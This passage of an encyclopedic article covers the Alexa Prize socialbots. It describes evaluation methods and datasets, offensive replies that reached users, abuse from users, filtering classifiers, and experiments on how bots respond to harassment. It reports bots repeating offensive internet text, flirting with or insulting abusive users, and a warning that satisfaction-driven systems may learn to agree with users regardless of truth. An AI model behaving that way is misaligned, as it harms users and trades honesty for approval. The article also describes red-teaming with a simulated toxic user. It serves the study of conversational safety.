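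Annotators agreed more often on most of the yes-or-no labels than on the scores or comparisons. The labels also better predicted how the students had rated their own conversations. Failures of common sense, irrelevant replies, contradictions and misread emotions were among the best predictors, while a bot's display of knowledge predicted little. About 15 to 20% of replies violated common sense, and around 10% ignored what the student had said.

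Labelling a conversation took a median of 15 minutes, compared with about 3 for scoring it as a whole. Finch and colleagues recommended using the single score to measure overall quality and adding the labels to find specific weaknesses. This supports Amazon's use of user ratings to rank the bots, though the study covered only four bots and one pool of annotators, so its findings may not generalize.

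### Automatic evaluation

Teams changed their bots too often for people to check every version, so several groups tried to automate the checking. For 2018, Amazon had annotators answer five yes-or-no questions about each reply in about 15,000 conversations. They found 80% of the replies comprehensible, 45% on topic and 16% interesting. Amazon trained models on these answers and gave them to the teams. The model for interesting replies was right 83% of the time, but always answering "no" would have been right 84% of the time.

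Other researchers tried to make better use of the user ratings. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) used 3,608 Alexa Prize conversations to train a model that compares conversations. The method first smooths the ratings, then discards training examples that appear to be noise. *Offline and Online Satisfaction Prediction in Open-Domain Conversational Systems* (2020) predicted satisfaction from users' behaviour during the conversation and tested its predictions on conversations from the 2018 competition.

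In 2023 Amazon gave the teams a classifier that picked out remarks in which users complained of being misunderstood, lost interest or pointed out a contradiction. Amazon combined the classifier's output with other signals, such as the tone of the user's voice, to predict ratings. See and Manning's results suggest a limit to this approach, since most users in their sample said nothing when the bot made a mistake.

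### What other researchers could use

Amazon published the teams' technical papers as proceedings after each edition, and later teams built on them. Gunrock, the 2018 winner, had a scheme for classifying what a user is doing in each remark. In 2020 Athena's team extended that scheme, and Stanford built its own classifier on Gunrock's model. Newcomers in 2018 reached an average rating of 3.35 one week into the semifinals, a level that took nine weeks to reach in 2017. They had both the first proceedings and Amazon's CoBot toolkit, so it is unclear how much the papers helped.

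Amazon collected and publicly released Topical-Chat, a dataset of more than 10,000 conversations between pairs of people on eight broad topics, including books, sports and politics. It built the conversations around people, works and other things that had been popular with socialbot users. Neither partner had a set role, unlike in some earlier datasets, where one plays an expert and the other a learner.

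Three 2020 teams, Audrey, Bernard and Chirpy Cardinal, trained language models on Topical-Chat. Amazon used the dataset for the reply generator it offered the teams that year. In 2023 it used the dataset again, together with a corpus from the 2017 team Edina, for its much larger Alexa models. Amazon also released a version of Topical-Chat with speech recognition errors added, after finding that its models performed poorly when the input contained such errors. Researchers who work only with typed text would not normally run into this problem.

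Stanford released its bot's code and the trained language model that See and Manning studied. Finch and colleagues published their conversations, annotations and software. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis* (2023) then used 1,634 of the labelled replies to test whether language models could do the annotators' job.

Sanghyun Yi and Alessandra Cervone, who had led teams in 2017, interned with Amazon's Alexa Prize group and helped build tools for later competitors.

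### Real users, private data

Alexa users spent more than 60,000 hours talking to the bots in the 2018 edition and more than 240,000 in 2020. They talked at home, with background noise, and for their own reasons rather than as paid research participants.

But the conversations were private, so See and Manning could not hire outside annotators or release their collection of 393,841 exchanges. Other researchers can study the published code and repeat the method, but cannot check how See and Manning classified the errors or look for errors the pair missed.

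Amazon also supplied the users, chose the measures and wrote the overviews of the results. Early in the 2017 competition, it sent more users to bots with higher ratings, which gave customers better conversations but left weaker teams with less data to learn from. In the semifinals, all bots received equal traffic. Only Amazon holds the data needed to recalculate the published averages or settle questions such as what happened to ratings in 2023.

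Finch and colleagues could publish their 400 conversations because the students knew in advance that they would be public. The researchers told the students to leave out identifying details and suggested making up personal information if that felt more comfortable. The published conversations may therefore include invented details, whereas an Alexa user who talked about a bad day at work was probably describing a real one.

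## Offensive and unsafe conversation: incidents, filters and experiments

In December 2018 the Reuters article *'Kill your foster parents'* (Dastin, 2018) reported that socialbots had said disturbing things to Alexa users. In 2017 a bot had spoken the words of the title to a customer, repeating a post from the discussion site Reddit without its context. The customer, in a review on Amazon's website, called the situation "a whole new level of creepy". Other bots had talked about sex acts and dog defecation.

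The article also disclosed that Amazon had discovered a hack in July 2018. Someone in China had broken into one of the student bots and compromised a digital key that could have opened transcripts of the bot's conversations, though without users' names. Amazon disabled the bot and made the students rebuild it with better security. The company said the attack had not affected its internal systems or any data that could identify a customer.

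Amazon would not discuss individual incidents. It called them "quite rare" given that millions of customers had used the socialbots, and said the three finalists alone had held 1.7 million conversations between August and November 2018. Rohit Prasad, Alexa's head scientist, said the company could not anticipate every problem because sensitivities change over time. One of Reuters' unnamed sources said Amazon had accepted the risk of public blunders to improve Alexa faster.

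Press reports like this one can show that such replies reached customers, but not how often. Reuters gave no count, and a user who heard something offensive and said "stop" would have left no public trace. Even one bad reply per 100,000 conversations would have produced 17 incidents among the finalists' 1.7 million, enough for a news story. In Amazon's own account, Ram and colleagues wrote that the frequency of incidents "remained low" in 2017, but they gave no number.

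### Text from the internet

Socialbots needed a lot of conversational text, and most of what was available came from Reddit, Twitter and film subtitles. A bot that retrieved sentences from these sources might repeat something offensive a stranger had written, as in the foster parents case, and a model trained on them might compose offensive sentences of its own. Heriot-Watt's team told Reuters that its bot developed a nasty personality after training on Reddit comments. The team then steered the bot away from risky subjects, but the bot still recited the Wikipedia entry on masturbation to a customer.

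Teams kept using Reddit because it was current and covered almost everything. Viola, the University of Southern California's bot in the 2021 edition, collected Reddit posts every day along with news and film data. It automatically removed profanity from this material, and a separate classifier checked the bot's candidate replies for offensive content (Cho, Shbita and colleagues, *Viola*, 2021).

### Word lists, shutdowns and classifiers

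Amazon's first safeguard was a list of offensive words, which it gave to the teams and used to monitor what the bots said. When a bot produced an offensive reply, Amazon notified the team and took the bot offline for at least six hours to give the students time to fix and test it. Amazon also required bots to suggest another topic when a user brought up a subject such as sex.

A short list of banned words misses many offensive remarks, but lengthening it blocks harmless ones. Amazon found, for example, that adding "ugly" and "devil" caused false alarms. In 2017 it therefore tested classifiers that learned from labelled examples which words and short phrases tended to appear in offensive remarks. For profanity, Ram and colleagues reported accuracy above 97% at a setting that caught 90% of cases. For racially offensive remarks, accuracy was 96% with 70% caught. For insults, which often contain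 no unusual words, accuracy was 93% but only 40% were caught.

Training a better classifier required far more examples than people could label by hand. *Detecting Offensive Content in Open-domain Conversations using Two Stage Semi-supervision* (Khatri, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2018) explained how Amazon produced 20 million examples automatically. Amazon started with a list of about 800 offensive words and ranked more than 5,000 Reddit forums by how often those words appeared. It assumed that forums where the words were common would also contain offensive comments without them.

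Amazon next trained a preliminary classifier on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments that people had labelled. It then took 10 million comments from the worst forums: 7 million that this classifier rated as probably offensive and 3 million that contained a listed word. It took another 10 million from the cleanest forums, all of which the classifier rated as probably harmless and none of which contained a listed word. Amazon trained the final classifier on these two sets.

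Amazon tested the new classifier on 5,929 remarks from the competition that people had labelled by hand. It was right 96% of the time, compared with 85% for a classifier trained only on the Wikipedia comments and 80.6% for the word list. About 74% of the remarks were harmless, so a program that flagged nothing would have done only slightly worse than the word list. The published examples from the test are things users said, such as "you're stupid", so the 96% is weaker evidence of how well the classifier would catch a bot's own bad replies.

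Amazon offered the classifier to teams as part of CoBot, and some teams added their own filters. According to Khatri and colleagues' overview of the 2018 edition, Brigham Young University's bot Eve sorted offensive words into three groups: plainly offensive words, words that often appear in offensive contexts, and words that might upset a particular user. The bot would discuss the last group only with the user's permission.

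None of this solved the problem of context. One socialbot described sex using words such as "deeper", which a blocklist could not reasonably ban. Cercas Curry and Rieser (2018), in *#MeToo*, recorded a clearer case from a chatbot outside the competition. When they told it "I love watching porn", it replied, "What shows do you prefer". The same reply would be appropriate after "I love watching comedies". A filter that checks only the bot's sentence cannot tell the two cases apart, and one that checks both sentences has to learn which combinations are objectionable.

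Before the 2017 launch, Amazon gave teams reports on how their bots handled profanity. By 2023 its certification included tests of how each bot handled inappropriate and sensitive topics. For 2023 Amazon also supplied a new classifier that combined a neural language model with a word list, and a separate check for personal information. Teams could run these tools on users' remarks and on their own bots' replies.

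Language models made such checks more important, because nobody could read all their replies in advance. The Czech team behind Alquist tested several models by having another language model play a deliberately toxic user. Johnston and colleagues reported that the team's safety classifiers flagged 10 to 20% of the replies as potentially unsafe, and that about a third of the flags were wrong. So roughly 7 to 13% of the replies were correctly flagged, and the classifiers may have missed other unsafe ones. Ordinary users would presumably have met fewer unsafe replies. Alquist's team added rules to its classifier and reported that the combination worked significantly better.

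### What users said to the bots

Alquist's abusive user was simulated, but many real users were abusive too. Amanda Cercas Curry worked on Heriot-Watt's socialbot Alana, and Verena Rieser was the team's faculty adviser. The New Statesman reported in 2021 that the severity and type of the abuse had been unexpected.

In a 2018 study, two researchers searched 360,000 conversations from the competition for sexually explicit remarks and found them in about 4%. They condensed a sample into 35 typical remarks, ranging from questions about the bot's gender to insults and demands for sex. They tried these on commercial assistants, older rule-based chatbots and systems trained on data, and sorted the 689 replies by type. For comparison, they used six chatbots designed for sexual conversation.

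The commercial assistants mostly avoided the issue by saying nothing, offering search results or claiming not to understand. Siri, however, usually told off users who insulted it. The systems that had learned from data often replied incoherently, and some flirted or returned the insult. The researchers' own model, trained on 20,000 Reddit exchanges with the profanity removed, also produced replies that sounded flirtatious.

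Cercas Curry and Rieser concluded that biased data had not caused the behaviour, but one small model is too little evidence for that conclusion. Removing swear words does not remove every flirtatious or demeaning exchange, so some bias may have stayed in the data. The result does show that filtering out profanity is not enough.

In their next study, *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019) asked which replies to abuse people considered appropriate. They collected 2,441 replies to 109 typical abusive remarks and recruited 472 people online to rate whether the replies would be acceptable in a workplace. Polite refusal scored highest, averaging 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. Flirting and insulting the user back scored lowest, at 0.34 each.

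Ratings varied with the rater's age and the remark being answered. Raters aged 45 and over gave jokes an average of 0.31, while those under 35 gave them about 0.44. After a sexual demand, an evasive answer scored slightly higher than a polite refusal. The differences between types of reply were small compared with the spread of individual ratings. Because the raters were onlookers, their ratings could not show what an abusive user would do next. The researchers acknowledged this and called for tests with real users.

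The Heriot-Watt group's *ConvAbuse* dataset (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser, 2021) contains 6,837 user remarks from real conversations with Alana, with a chatbot that sold carbon offsets, and with a version of ELIZA, the 1960s program that imitates a psychotherapist. Eight gender studies students labelled the remarks, with at least three judging each one. They saw the preceding turns and marked the severity, type and target of any abuse.

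Users aimed 92% of the abuse at the bot, whereas people on Twitter mostly abuse third parties. About 40% of the abuse was sexual harassment, 19% was sexism and 12% attacked the bot's intelligence. Alana, the only one of the three systems with a female voice, received more sexual and sexist abuse than the other two. But it was also the only one that people spoke to aloud, and the three served different purposes, so the voice may not be the whole reason. The dataset also cannot show how common abuse was, because the researchers chose many of the conversations for their offensive words.

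The difference from social media affects how well filters detect abuse. A classifier trained on ConvAbuse detected abuse in these conversations about as well as one trained on roughly 40 times as many Wikipedia comments, and clearly better than one trained on a similar number of Wikipedia comments. The researchers released the remarks from the other two systems, but Amazon's rules required them to keep Alana's private.

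### Testing replies on offensive users

Stanford's team ran the kind of live test that the Heriot-Watt researchers had called for. Li, Soylu and Manning (2021), in *Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents' Response Strategies against Offensive Users*, collected 13,276 conversations with offensive remarks between May and August 2020. When a user said something plainly offensive, the bot picked one way of responding and used it for the whole conversation. The researchers counted how many users offended again.

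| Bot's response | Conversations | Users who offended again | Average turns until next offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politely declines to discuss it | 1,724 | 91.8% | 1.0 |
| Declines and changes the topic | 1,759 | 46.6% | 7.3 |
| Declines, uses the user's name and changes the topic | 860 | 40.6% | 8.6 |
| Sympathises and changes the topic | 1,814 | 43.2% | 6.7 |
| Objects to the remark and changes the topic | 1,859 | 47.1% | 6.8 |
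| Asks why the user said it | 1,755 | 95.2% | 1.1 |

Changing the topic made by far the biggest difference. "I'd rather not talk about that" leaves the user with nothing to answer, whereas adding a question about a favourite musician gives them something else to talk about. Asking users for a reason did worst. The researchers had hoped it would make them reflect, but it prompted them to repeat themselves. Some may have been answering the question, since the count included any later remark that contained an offensive phrase.

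The effect of using the user's name is less certain. The bot could use a name only if the user had volunteered one, and people who introduce themselves may be more cooperative anyway. When the bot didn't change the topic, using a name made almost no difference. The Stanford team's 2020 paper on its bot had reported that a name helped when the bot declined and hurt when it asked why, but in the later study both differences were tiny and in the opposite direction.

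Li and colleagues warned against judging replies by these numbers alone. Alexa had a female voice by default and more than half of the offensive remarks were sexual, so a bot that cheerfully moves on could imply that harassment has no consequences. Their results suggest a compromise, in which the bot calls the remark inappropriate before changing the topic. After this reply, 47.1% of users offended again, compared with 46.6% when the bot merely declined.

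In 2023, the team behind Thaurus, the bot from the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid, argued that users who are always steered to another topic may feel ignored and lose interest. The bot classified remarks as neutral, controversial or sexual and checked whether they were aimed at the bot. It then let users express their opinions without giving its own. In conversations where this feature applied, the average user rating was 3.328 with it and 2.949 without it, according to Johnston and colleagues.

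The gain of 0.38 points is large by the competition's standards, but a higher rating does not prove that the replies were safer. Users who want to talk about sex or air their prejudices may well prefer a bot that lets them. Cercas Curry and Rieser had warned in 2018 that systems judged by customer satisfaction could learn to agree with users regardless of what is true or morally right. To find out whether Thaurus also made conversations safer, the team would have needed to count unsafe replies or repeated offences, as in Stanford's test.

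### Use in later safety research

Research on conversational safety took up how a system should respond to abuse, as well as how to stop it from being offensive unprompted. Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021) treated the two as separate hazards in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*. They called the failure to respond properly to offensive content the "yea-sayer effect" and reviewed Heriot-Watt's experiments among the possible remedies. They also cautioned that a reply can do well when measured by repeat offences and still be inadequate. Rieser co-wrote the paper, so this influence came partly from the same people continuing their work.

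Larger language models had the same weakness. *Just Say No* (2021) tested models on 500 offensive Reddit threads and reported that DialoGPT, a model trained on Reddit conversations, replied offensively about 30% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-3 about 41%. Further training on safe conversations reduced the offensive replies but did not eliminate them.

*@GrokSet* (2026) reports that only 0.09% of public replies by Grok, the chatbot that answers posts on the social network X, were toxic enough to count as safety failures. This rate is not comparable with Alquist's 10 to 20%, which came from conversations with a simulated abuser. But Grok's failures look similar to the socialbots'. In the cases that the researchers read, Grok did not comply with any direct request for dangerous help. It failed when it copied a hostile user's tone or treated a request for toxic language as a matter of style.
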